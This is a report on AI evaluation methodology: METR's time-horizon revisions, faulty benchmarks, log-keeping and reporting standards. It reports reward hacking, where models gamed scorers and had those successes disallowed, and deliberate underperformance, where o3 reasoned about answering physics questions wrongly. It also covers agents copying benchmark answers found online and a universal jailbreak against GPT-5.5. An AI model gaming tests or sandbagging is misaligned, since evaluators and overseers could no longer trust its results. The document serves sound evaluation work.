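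METR also replaced Vivaria, the software it had built in 2023 to run its tests, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It then produced new estimates for 14 of the 33 models in the old series. It left out the others because they were no longer available, needed large changes to the harness, or had been too far behind the leading models at release to affect the trend. METR had to run the new tasks on Vivaria for two of the 14, because their developer withdrew them before METR could test them on Inspect. Evaluators who expect to revise a test should therefore run the new tasks on older models while those models are still available.

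The new estimates moved in both directions. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. METR had changed two components at once, so these figures alone cannot show which change was responsible. It separated them by running several models under both harnesses. For OpenAI's o3, whose published horizon rose from 94 to 121 minutes, the comparison gave these estimates:

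| Task set | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old set, 170 tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New set, 228 tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks raised the estimate by 22 minutes with the Vivaria harness and by 41 with Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the estimate by 16 minutes on the old tasks but raised it by 3 on the new ones. Readers therefore can't correct an old score for the change of harness by adding or subtracting a fixed number of minutes.

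METR concludes that most of the change in the models' results came from the tasks and from chance, and a smaller part from the harness. On the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher with Vivaria, which suggests they were somewhat sensitive to its prompts or control loop. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result rose from 122 to 164 minutes when METR changed only the harness, but its task scores did not differ significantly between the two harnesses, so the rise could be due to chance.

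METR notes that the new estimates generally lie inside the confidence intervals of the old ones. This offers limited reassurance, because the intervals allow for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, while the two versions share most of their tasks. Their estimates should therefore differ by less than the intervals allow.

The revision also changed the trend. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which slightly changes the quantity it is estimating. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that trend still uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Anyone who combines two versions in one trend should mark which version each point comes from, as METR does.

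### The correction of March 2026

Five weeks later the numbers moved again, this time without any change to the tasks, the harness or the models' answers. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the mistake. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The horizon h is the task length at which p is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program penalised large values of β (regularisation), which made every curve slightly too shallow.

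A shallow curve overstates the horizon of a strong model. Such a model succeeds at most of the available tasks, so the program has few long tasks from which to estimate where success drops to half. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 70 minutes. Its curve reaches 50 per cent at about 8.5 hours if β is 0.7 and at about 11.8 hours if β is 0.6, so a small error in the slope changes the result by more than three hours.

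METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, cutting the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. One of these models was Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had added to the series on 20 February. AIGazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record* gives METR's original estimate for the model as about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. METR's corrected estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the lower figure. AIGazine is a secondary source, but its figure implies a fall of about 17 per cent, which is consistent with METR's description of the correction.

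METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current estimates, lists the correction in a dated log, but the series kept the label "Time Horizon 1.1". Two people could cite that version for Claude Opus 4.6 and give figures two and a half hours apart. In the Network's scheme, the corrected series would be 1.1.1. Until a series has such a number, anyone citing it should add the date they read the estimate. The January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also predate the correction.

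This patch probably moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 more than the new tasks and harness together moved the one for Claude Opus 4.5. Reasonable changes to the analysis can shift an estimate as much. When METR altered the records so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. The curve no longer had to be shallow to account for a few odd failures on easy tasks, so it fell more steeply for long tasks. Other plausible curves gave 50 per cent horizons for the model that differed by a factor of about 1.5. METR found that estimates from reasonable analysis choices generally stayed within its wide confidence intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty.

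### Deciding what counts as a success

A scorer can also record a success that the evaluator does not want to count. For instance, a model asked to make a program faster might alter the timer instead, and the automatic scorer might accept the result. Evaluators call this reward hacking. Someone has to decide whether such a run passes or fails, and that decision is part of the scorer's version.

METR's test of GPT-5.4, added to its time-horizon series in April 2026, shows how much a result can depend on scoring. According to OpenAI, the recorded successes at first implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. METR's reviewers found that some of these successes came from reward hacking, and disallowing them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was about 12 hours, so the change moved GPT-5.4 from ahead of it to far behind.

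METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. Reviewers may reject a legitimate shortcut, and the search may miss a hack. OpenAI recommends that reports explain which successes the evaluators disallowed and why, and how much the result depends on that judgement. The simplest way to show this is to publish the estimate both with those successes allowed and with them disallowed.

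The gap was much wider for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classified as cheating count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the higher figure is not a usable measurement. Readers still need to know the scoring rule to interpret either figure.

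### Correcting faulty tests

Faulty tasks can lower a score as well as raise it. A scorer may require a detail that the task doesn't specify, or the model may need a file that is missing. OpenAI considers such faults common enough that evaluators should always check for them.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, is a prominent case. A model must repair a fault in a real software project, and test programs check whether the repair works. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers an audit of the set that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had test programs that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer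 a useful measure of coding ability.

The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, which were ones that models tended to fail. If the other 362 problems were sound, about 16 per cent of the whole set would be faulty, but the audit could not establish that they were. Tests that accept wrong solutions are more likely to be found among the problems that models usually pass. Removing only the faults found in this sample would therefore tend to raise scores and leave in place any errors that favour the models. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome because its own models compete on the benchmark, so a check of the same problems by an organisation without such an interest would strengthen the finding.

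Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), published in June, accompanied an update to FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The update addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest group, had 50 problems when it launched in July 2025 and has 43 in the new version. Because the problems differ, and the accepted answers may too, scores from the two versions do not belong in one ranking unless someone has recalculated the older ones.

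### Re-scoring after a correction

Suppose a test has 200 tasks and an audit finds that the scorer accepts incomplete work on 20 of them. Model A often submitted incomplete work on those tasks and passed 16, while model B passed 4. The evaluator removes all 20 tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, original test | 130 of 200 | 124 of 200 |
| Original score | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| Passed among the 20 faulty tasks | 16 | 4 |
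| Passed among the remaining 180 | 114 | 120 |
| Corrected score | 63.3% | 66.7% |

Removing the faulty tasks turns Model A's 3-point lead into a 3.3-point deficit. The item-level records show which tasks each model passed, so the evaluator did not need to run either model again. The evaluator subtracts each model's passes on the faulty tasks and divides by the 180 tasks that remain.

The evaluator could not have worked out the corrected scores from the totals alone. Model A's 130 passes could have included anywhere from none to all 20 of the faulty tasks, so its corrected score could have been anywhere from 110 to 130 out of 180, or 61.1 to 72.2 per cent. Model B's range would have been 57.8 to 68.9 per cent. These ranges overlap so much that the evaluator could not have told which model was ahead.

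Item-level records also help to judge whether the new ranking reflects a real difference. Suppose that on the 180 sound tasks both models passed 102, only A passed 12, and only B passed 18. B leads by 6 tasks, but the standard error of that lead is roughly the square root of the 30 tasks on which the models differ, or about 5.5, so the lead could easily be chance. The corrected results no longer favour A, but they are not strong evidence that B is better.

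The evaluator might prefer to repair the 20 tasks. If only the scorer was wrong, a corrected scorer can mark the stored outputs. For a programming task, these must include the files the model produced as well as its final message. If the instructions were wrong, both models need new runs, but only on those 20 tasks. Combining the new results with those from the other 180 is reasonable only if the models, the harness and its limits have stayed the same.

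For the 19 models that METR did not re-estimate, one could use the old results for each task to recalculate their horizons without the 15 removed tasks, but measuring their performance on the 73 added tasks would require new runs. METR published its data for both versions and the analysis code, so outsiders can repeat the calculations without access to the task texts.

### Private test sets

Keeping tasks private reduces the risk that models train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for faults. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public, but publication also made it easy for the problems to end up in training data.

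METR keeps about 85 per cent of its tasks private. When it tests an open model through an outside provider, it requires a provider that does not retain the data. The public tasks allow a rough check for contamination, since a model that trained on them should do worse when the evaluator leaves them out. When METR left them out, the 50 per cent time horizon of most models changed by 5 to 10 per cent, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

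A drop that large could indicate contamination. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five public tasks in AI research. Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which Claude Opus 4.5 had never done. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Claude Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks elsewhere that involve optimising a program. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how strongly a few tasks can affect the result. That seems more likely than contamination, although the evidence depends partly on Anthropic's word.

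An evaluator can publish details of a private test without releasing its tasks. METR publishes the topics and lengths of its tasks, among other things, and *How to game the METR plot* used this information to point out that only 14 tasks in the original set took people between one and four hours. The time horizons of leading models were in that range for much of 2025, so a few tasks strongly influenced the estimates. The post also argues that a developer who knows the topics could train for them, even inadvertently. Publishing these details therefore brings back some of the risk that keeping the tasks private was meant to remove.

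An outside reviewer could also inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer could draw a random sample, solve the tasks or check their reference solutions, and publish the share found faulty. If 6 tasks in a sample of 60 were faulty, the estimate for the whole test would be 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 5 to 20 per cent. The sample has to include tasks that models pass as well as tasks they fail. The review applies only to the version inspected, so the owner also needs to show that later results came from the same tasks. Cryptographic methods can do this without revealing the tasks.

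## Recording a run so that others can check it

An evaluator can correct a score without new runs, as in the example of models A and B, only if it kept the right records. It has to decide what to record before the run starts, because afterwards it may be unable to recover the exact text the harness sent to the model, the model name the endpoint returned, or the reason an answer stopped halfway.

### The minimum record

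In guidance from July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs, because summary figures such as mean accuracy are not enough on their own. The table lists the records it asks for and the main question each helps to answer.

| What to keep | Later question |
|---|---|
| Task log: the tested model's inputs, outputs and use of tools | Does the score follow from what the model did? |
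| Judge log: what a judging model received and returned | Did the judge apply the scoring rule correctly? |
| Model version | Would a re-run test the same model? |
| Provider | Could the host's limits or numerical precision explain a different result? |
| Code commit | Which version of the harness and scorer produced the result? |
| Settings for sampling, prompts and scoring | Can someone else run the test in the same way? |
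| Tags for the purpose of the run and its relation to other runs | Is this the final result or one of the trial runs? |

A commit is a saved state of a program's code, identified by a hash. If a tester edits a file and runs the test without committing the change, the recorded hash points to code that did not produce the result. The log should therefore note any uncommitted changes. It should also list the versions of the software libraries, since a newer library was enough to select 1,000 different items in the product-matching test.

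Tags matter because evaluators usually run a test many times while they fix bugs and adjust prompts. The Network advises them to make these adjustments on items they don't use for the reported score. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final evaluation. Without tags, a reader can't tell whether the evaluator tuned the prompts on the same items that produced the score, which would tend to inflate it.

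This guidance formally excludes tests of agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take many steps on their own, but many of its practices also apply to them. An agent's instructions may come partly from the benchmark, partly from the harness and partly from the model's provider. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that this makes it hard to reconstruct what the agent saw. The safest record is the complete prompt as the harness sent it. The paper also recommends logging what the scorer received, its scoring rule and its decision.

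### What an Inspect log contains

Inspect, the framework to which METR moved its tests, writes a log of this kind automatically. Batzner and colleagues describe its main parts:

| Part of the log | Contents |
|---|---|
| eval | Task, dataset, model, software versions and generation settings |
| plan | The steps that the harness carried out for each item |
| samples | The full trace of each attempt at each item |
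| reductions | Combined scores for items with several attempts |
| results | Total scores from each scorer |
| stats | Start and end times and summary counts |

For a test with 40 tasks and ten attempts at each, "samples" would hold 400 entries. An entry can include the messages, the tool calls, the correct answer, the score, the number of tokens, the time taken, any error and why the model stopped. The reason for stopping shows whether a wrong answer was complete or was cut off by the length limit.

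The samples may also contain the exact model name that the endpoint returned, even when the settings give only a product name. The scorer's parameters include the identity of a judging model only if whoever wrote the scorer put it there, so evaluators who write their own scorers should check that it is recorded.

A common log format makes it easier to study many tests at once. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) covers only benchmarks with an Inspect version, partly because one program, Inspect Scout, could then search all their logs. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that converts logs from other supported formats into Scout's, but users still need the source transcripts to regenerate a report with excerpts. Evaluators should keep the original log even after converting it.

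### A shared format for results

Inspect logs describe runs in Inspect. Batzner and colleagues designed the Every Eval Ever schema, a fixed list of fields with rules for their contents, to hold results from any harness, paper or leaderboard. Each record describes one run in five blocks:

- The source block gives who produced the result, whether they were the model's developer or an outsider, and whether the score came from a run or from a document.
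- The model block gives the model's name and the platform or local software that ran it.
- The configuration block gives settings such as temperature and maximum output length.
- The results block gives each score with its range, its uncertainty and whether a higher number is better.
- The optional item-level block points to a companion file with one line per item.

The results block also has to define each measure exactly. Perplexity, for instance, measures how badly a model predicts a text. Two programs calculated the same total prediction error for Llama-2-7B on the same text but gave perplexities of 5.47 and 8.79, because one averaged the error over tokens and the other over words.

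The schema has few required fields, so contributors can enter old results that lack most of their settings. A stricter format would have excluded much of the collection, which held more than 200,000 results by May 2026. However, many records lack the detail needed to re-run the evaluation. Every record names the model, but averaged over the 31 source formats, only 27 per cent name the platform and 23 per cent give the temperature. An automatic check verifies each record's form, but not whether its contents are true or complete.

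Every run receives its own identifier, because an identifier computed from the model and settings would merge two runs that share these but differ in something nobody recorded. The drawback is that the same result may enter the collection twice, and analysts then have to remove the duplicates.

The main record gives the companion file's location, number of rows and hash. The file can contain prompts, outputs, reference answers and scores. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) shows that changing the rule that extracts the answer moved one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent without any change to the outputs. Anyone with the outputs can apply both rules and see the difference. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and found that none came with item-level outputs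 for the tasks in question.

Totals can also hide differences between models. In one of Singh's comparisons, the total scores of two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.58 percentage points on 1,000 problems. On 17.7 per cent of the problems, one version was right and the other was wrong, but these differences nearly cancelled out.

Batzner and colleagues provide converters for logs from HELM, Inspect and the EleutherAI harness, but conversion can introduce errors. For example, if an item in an EleutherAI log has no numeric score, the converter scores it zero and marks the answer incorrect. Readers of the converted file cannot distinguish that item from a wrong answer, so the original log is better evidence than the converted file.

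The maintainers do not edit a record once they have accepted it. They publish corrections and retractions separately, so someone who cited the old score can still find it and see what was wrong.

### An invented record with three fields removed

The following record describes an invented test of whether a model can answer questions about insurance policies. Its simplified layout combines fields from the Network's guidance and the schema.

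| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | 7f3a-21 |
| Evaluation | PolicyQuestions 2.1.0, 400 items |
| Purpose | Only final run, after six tuning runs on other items |
| Evaluator | Third party |
| Model and provider | larch-2-2026-06-11, developer's own endpoint |
| Code commit | 9c41e07, no unsaved changes |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, output limit 4,000 tokens |
| Judge | birch-1-2026-03-02, judging prompt version 3 |
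| Score | 286 of 400, or 71.5 per cent |
| Item-level file | 400 rows, with the file's hash |

Without the item-level file, nobody can recompute the 286 passes. A second party could re-run the test, but if it got 66 per cent, it could not tell which answers had changed or whether the original score included empty answers or scoring errors.

If the file were restored but the record had no information about the judge, a second party could score the stored answers with its own judge. Suppose it got 67 per cent. The evaluator might have made a mistake, or the two judges might differ in strictness, and the record would not help to decide which.

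Removing the purpose field does the least visible damage. The second party could recompute the score and re-run the test, and both checks might appear to succeed. But it would not know whether the evaluator ran the final test once or reported the best of seven runs. If the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of seven will average about 2 points above the mean. A single re-run that came out 2 points lower would look like chance.

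### Manifests and hashed calls

An evaluator could also put false information in the purpose field or change an answer after the run. A manifest, the list of file names and hashes already used to identify weights, partly protects against later changes.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to look for hazards in engineered systems and keeps detailed records of each run. Similar records would suit an evaluation harness. For each run, the tool writes a manifest with the code commit, model, temperature, random seed, full command, and hashes of the system description and governing instructions. For each call to a model, it adds a line to a separate log with the time, settings, token counts, any error, and hashes of the prompt and response. By default it doesn't store the text of prompts or responses, which limits how much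 sensitive data it keeps.

A reviewer who later receives a prompt can compute its hash and compare it with the log. Tetteh and colleagues write that the hash trail "proves what was sent and received", but this claims too much for a log that the user of the tool controls. Someone could change a wrong answer to a right one, compute a new hash and replace the old line. To make later changes detectable, the evaluator has to place a hash beyond its own control:

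1. At the end of the run, the evaluator hashes every log file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It hashes the manifest itself, which gives one short string for the whole run.
3. It sends this string to an outside party or publishes it with a date.
4. Anyone who later receives the logs repeats the calculation and compares the results.

If the hashes match, the files have not changed since that date. The evaluator could still have invented the answers before computing the hashes, or run the test several times and discarded the poor results. Announcing each run before it starts makes discarded runs easier to notice. A provider's own record of the calls would be stronger evidence, if the provider and evaluator did not collude. An auditor can also check a random sample of the hashed logs.

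Another drawback of storing only hashes is that nobody can score a hash. If the text is lost, sending the same prompt again will often produce a different answer with a different hash. Hashes also protect short texts poorly. If the only possible answers are A, B, C and D, anyone can hash all four letters and see which one matches.

Hashes are more useful when the text exists elsewhere but the evaluator isn't allowed to publish it. Singh lacked permission to republish some of the sources in the audit, so released their addresses and version identifiers, the hashes of the captured files and a program to retrieve the sources. A reader can download a source and check whether it is the version Singh used.

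### What transcripts revealed that scores hid

A transcript is the part of a log that shows, in order, what a model received, wrote and did. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, set out a method for studying transcripts. The researchers come mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, with others from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and elsewhere. Their seven steps are:

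1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Collect and organise the logs.
3. Read some of them.
4. Turn the general question into specific signs to look for.
5. Build a scanner, a program or language model that searches for those signs.
6. Validate the scanner, usually against human labels.
7. Use the results, for instance to flag faulty tasks or in a statistical analysis.

The researchers applied the method to Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the failed attempts, they found that models had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped partway through. The scorer had counted these refusals as failures, just like attempts in which the model lacked the skill. The difference is important in a test of dangerous abilities because a model that refuses today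 might do the task under different instructions.

Dubois and colleagues first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, since models refuse in many ways. They then had a language model read whole transcripts and sort them into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. It had to read to the end because some models refused at first and later did the task.

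The second step can distort a result. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs before their analysis, which is reasonable if whatever interrupted them was unrelated to the tasks. But suppose a model passes 180 of 400 attempts and 40 others crash. Its score is 45 per cent if crashes count as failures and 50 per cent if the evaluator drops them. The log should keep the crashed runs and the reason for excluding them.

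Kirgis and colleagues found a larger problem in τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether an AI agent can serve airline customers while following the company's rules. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed relatively often, and examined the transcripts. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, in another eight, the instructions were ambiguous, and in the remaining eight, the database, a tool or the scoring contained an error.

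Their measure, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task five times in a row. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average across 13 models from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. If both averages weight every task equally, the models scored only about 1.6 per cent on the 25 tasks removed. The 40.0 per cent may be somewhat too high, however, because the search for faulty tasks, like the audit of SWE-bench Verified, began with tasks that models failed.

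Transcripts also revealed a difference that would matter to an airline choosing between models with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, a simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Kirgis and colleagues review other evaluators' transcripts and find some errors that raise scores and others that lower them. Some agents in a cybersecurity test found the exact answers in online articles, which inflated their scores. In another test, researchers at the non-profit Transluce raised performance by 10 per cent just by installing missing software packages. Before adjusting a score, evaluators need to check whether an agent's behaviour affected the outcome. If an agent tries to cheat only on tasks that it then fails, the attempts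 may be a safety concern, but they have not raised its score.

### Checking the automated readers

People cannot read every transcript of a large test, so both groups used language models to read them and checked the models' findings against human judgements. Kirgis and colleagues checked two models and a separate manual review by Amazon AGI against their own list of 25 faulty tasks. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that were on this list, and recall is the share of listed tasks that were flagged.

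| Reader | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AGI, manual | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

The two models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. Removing every task that GPT-5 flagged would have discarded 12 that the researchers considered sound. So the models were useful for choosing what people should read, but not for deciding which tasks to remove.

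The list is not a perfect standard either. The two human teams disagreed on 9 of the 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues also drew up their list after seeing an initial set of the models' flags, which may have made the models' recall look higher than it would against an independent list.

Dubois and colleagues report much better agreement for refusals. On 400 labelled samples, the scanner's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.998 for detecting whether a refusal had occurred. Its choice among the four groups matched the human label in 99.0 per cent of cases. Refusals are easier to recognise than faulty tasks, which helps to explain the difference. But a single researcher on the project labelled the samples, and the team changed the definition of an indirect refusal after reviewing the results. Fresh samples labelled by other people would be a stronger test.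 The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model produced these figures.

A scanner may not do equally well on another evaluator's logs. Dubois and colleagues recommend validating it again whenever the scanning model changes. They also recommend checking a sample of the transcripts it did not flag, to find what it missed. Having the scanner cite the relevant lines makes its findings easier to verify.

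### The costs and hazards of keeping logs

Storing the full prompt for every call can take a lot of space, because an agent usually sends the whole conversation so far with each one. A million tokens of English take about 4 megabytes, so a test with 1,000 attempts of that length needs about 4 gigabytes if no text is repeated. If each attempt has 100 calls and the prompt grows steadily to a million tokens, storing every prompt in full takes about 200 gigabytes. The harness can avoid this by storing each message once and recording which messages went into each call.

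Reading the logs may cost more than storing them. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, one automated pass through the same 1,000 attempts would cost $2,000, and developing a good scanner takes several passes. Critics say the money might be better spent on more tasks or repeated runs. Kirgis and colleagues answer that reading a few logs closely is more informative than additional runs, and that the reading model processes each transcript only a few times, while an agent calls its model at every step. Evaluators with small budgets can start by reading a sample of both successful and failed attempts.

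Logs of conversations with real users may contain names, health details or passwords. Dubois and colleagues include removing personal data in their second step. Redacting a copy is best, since the deleted passages might later explain a score, although privacy law may require the evaluator to delete the original too. A redacted file has a new hash, so the manifest should list both versions and say what kind of material the evaluator removed.

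In a test of dangerous abilities, the most informative transcripts are often those in which the model succeeded, and these may contain working instructions for an attack. An evaluator can publish the scores and hashes while keeping the text on restricted machines, but then outsiders cannot recompute the result. Scanning the transcripts with a commercial model exposes their contents to its provider, and any scanning model may refuse to analyse them.

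Published logs reveal the test questions, often with complete solutions that agents may find online. Kirgis and colleagues cite web-browsing agents that found benchmark datasets on public sites and copied the answers. The researchers propose redacting logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access to address contamination, privacy and trade secrets. An evaluator can also publish the logs of a few public tasks and hold back the rest until it retires the test.

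An evaluator's log may lack the model's full written reasoning, because providers may return only a summary of it or none at all. In tests by Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should intentionally answer physics questions incorrectly because performing too well would bring a penalty. An evaluator who saw only the final answers could have mistaken deliberate errors for a lack of knowledge. The log should therefore state whether it contains the full reasoning, a summary or none. If the reasoning is missing, a scan that finds no sign of deliberate failure is weak evidence that the model did not fail on purpose.

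## Writing the report that accompanies a result

Most readers of an evaluation see only a score in a launch announcement or on a leaderboard, with whatever the evaluator chose to write beside it. They never see the logs, so they have to work out from that text which claims the score supports and whether anyone could check it.

### What a reader needs beside the score

| Item | What the evaluator should state | Likely mistake without it |
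|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the test was meant to find out, and for which use | The reader applies the score to a different question |
| Tested system | Model version, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | The reader assumes the result covers another product |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, turns, attempts and time, and the cost | A limit on spending looks like a limit on ability |
| Elicitation | How the evaluator tried to draw out the model's best performance | A half-hearted test looks like a weak model |
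| Validity checks | How the evaluator looked for cheating, refusals, leaked or faulty tasks and deliberate failure, and how it scored the cases it found | The reader takes every pass and failure at face value |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval, and which kinds of variation it covers | A chance difference looks like a real one |
| Evaluator | Who ran the test, who paid, and any ties to the developer | The reader cannot allow for the evaluator's interests |

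A report should state its claim first, because the claim determines what the rest should contain. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook separates claims about what a model can do, how models compare, and how well safeguards resist attack. Suppose a model's filters block 84 per cent of harmful requests that testers typed in plainly. That figure describes casual misuse and is nearly useless for predicting what an expert could do. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that works across many requests. They then built a custom harness that reused the pattern from one turn to the next. A report on safeguards therefore has to describe the attacker that the testers imitated, including the attacker's tools and budget.

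The budget matters in the same way for claims about ability. If a model's results are still improving at the highest limit tested, OpenAI recommends calling the score a lower bound. It also recommends giving the expected cost of each success where the evaluator can measure repeated attempts. If a model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts and each attempt costs $5, someone who can keep trying would pay about $250 per success on average, even though the success rate alone makes the model look harmless.

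Some validity checks produce mixed evidence, and the evaluator should report all of it. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it had reason to think that a high score could lead its developer to block its release. The model answered almost every question correctly. But in 52 per cent of these samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised that its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control samples. The correct answers are reassuring, though less so than if the model had not noticed the test.

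*What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED) for the international network of AI institutes, gives a worked example of reporting uncertainty. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy on similar questions is 74 to 89 per cent. Another model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better. Item-level records would allow a more precise comparison than checking whether the two intervals overlap.

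The uncertainty interval around a score depends on what the score is used to estimate. A model that always gives the same answers will score exactly 83 on those 100 questions every time, but its score on similar questions is still quite uncertain. Executive Gov, a trade publication, reports that NIST's AI 800-3 treats these as two measures that need separate calculations. NIST illustrates its preferred statistical method with 22 models on three benchmarks. An evaluator who reports "83 ± 7" should say whether the 7 applies to the score on that test or to the score on similar questions.

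### Four documents on what to report

NIST is one of several organisations that have written guidance on such reports. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The draft is voluntary guidance on benchmarks that a computer can run and score automatically. No final version appears to have followed by 24 November 2026, when the NIST centre responsible for it asked for comments on another draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026; "SI" stands for super intelligence). Anyone citing AI 800-2 should therefore call it a draft and give its date. The centre has also changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes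 first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports.

STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. Its first version covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Developers following it would therefore explain how each test relates to a particular threat and report how human experts or novices perform on the same questions. A model's score of 60 per cent on laboratory problems is more worrying if specialists average 40 than if they average 90.

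| Document | Kind of document | Evaluations covered | Notable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft government guidance | Automated benchmarks | Measures of uncertainty, item-level results, carefully qualified claims |
| ISED's guidance | Government post for a network of institutes | Evaluations in general | Conflicts of interest, reasons for withholding material |
| STREAM | Standard proposed by researchers | Chemical and biological tests in developers' reports | Link to a threat, human comparison scores |
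| OpenAI's playbook | Recommendations from a developer | Third-party tests of frontier models | Budget, elicitation, checks for cheating and deliberate failure |

The documents agree that a report should describe the test, the model and the limits of the result, but they leave out different details. OpenAI's closing list of details to report does not include statistical uncertainty or the evaluator's relationship with the developer. ISED asks for both, but its section on the tested system mentions the version, temperature and prompts and omits how many tokens or attempts the model had. It does not discuss reward hacking either. A report that followed only one of these two documents could leave out something that changes what its score means.

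OpenAI's emphasis on strong elicitation also suits a developer, because elicitation produces higher scores as well as helping to reveal dangerous abilities. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. That is reasonable when the purpose is to find out what users could achieve with the product, but readers comparing companies would want to know whether each company's model had received similar help.

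Other organisations' accounts of the NIST draft suggest that it comes closer to treating results as data for others to reuse. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI* (Smith, 2026) describes the draft's advice to document whether a benchmark measures the ability of interest directly or by proxy. The draft also treats whether to allow internet access during a test as an important decision, since a model may search for the answers. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft asks evaluators to consider releasing item-level results and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

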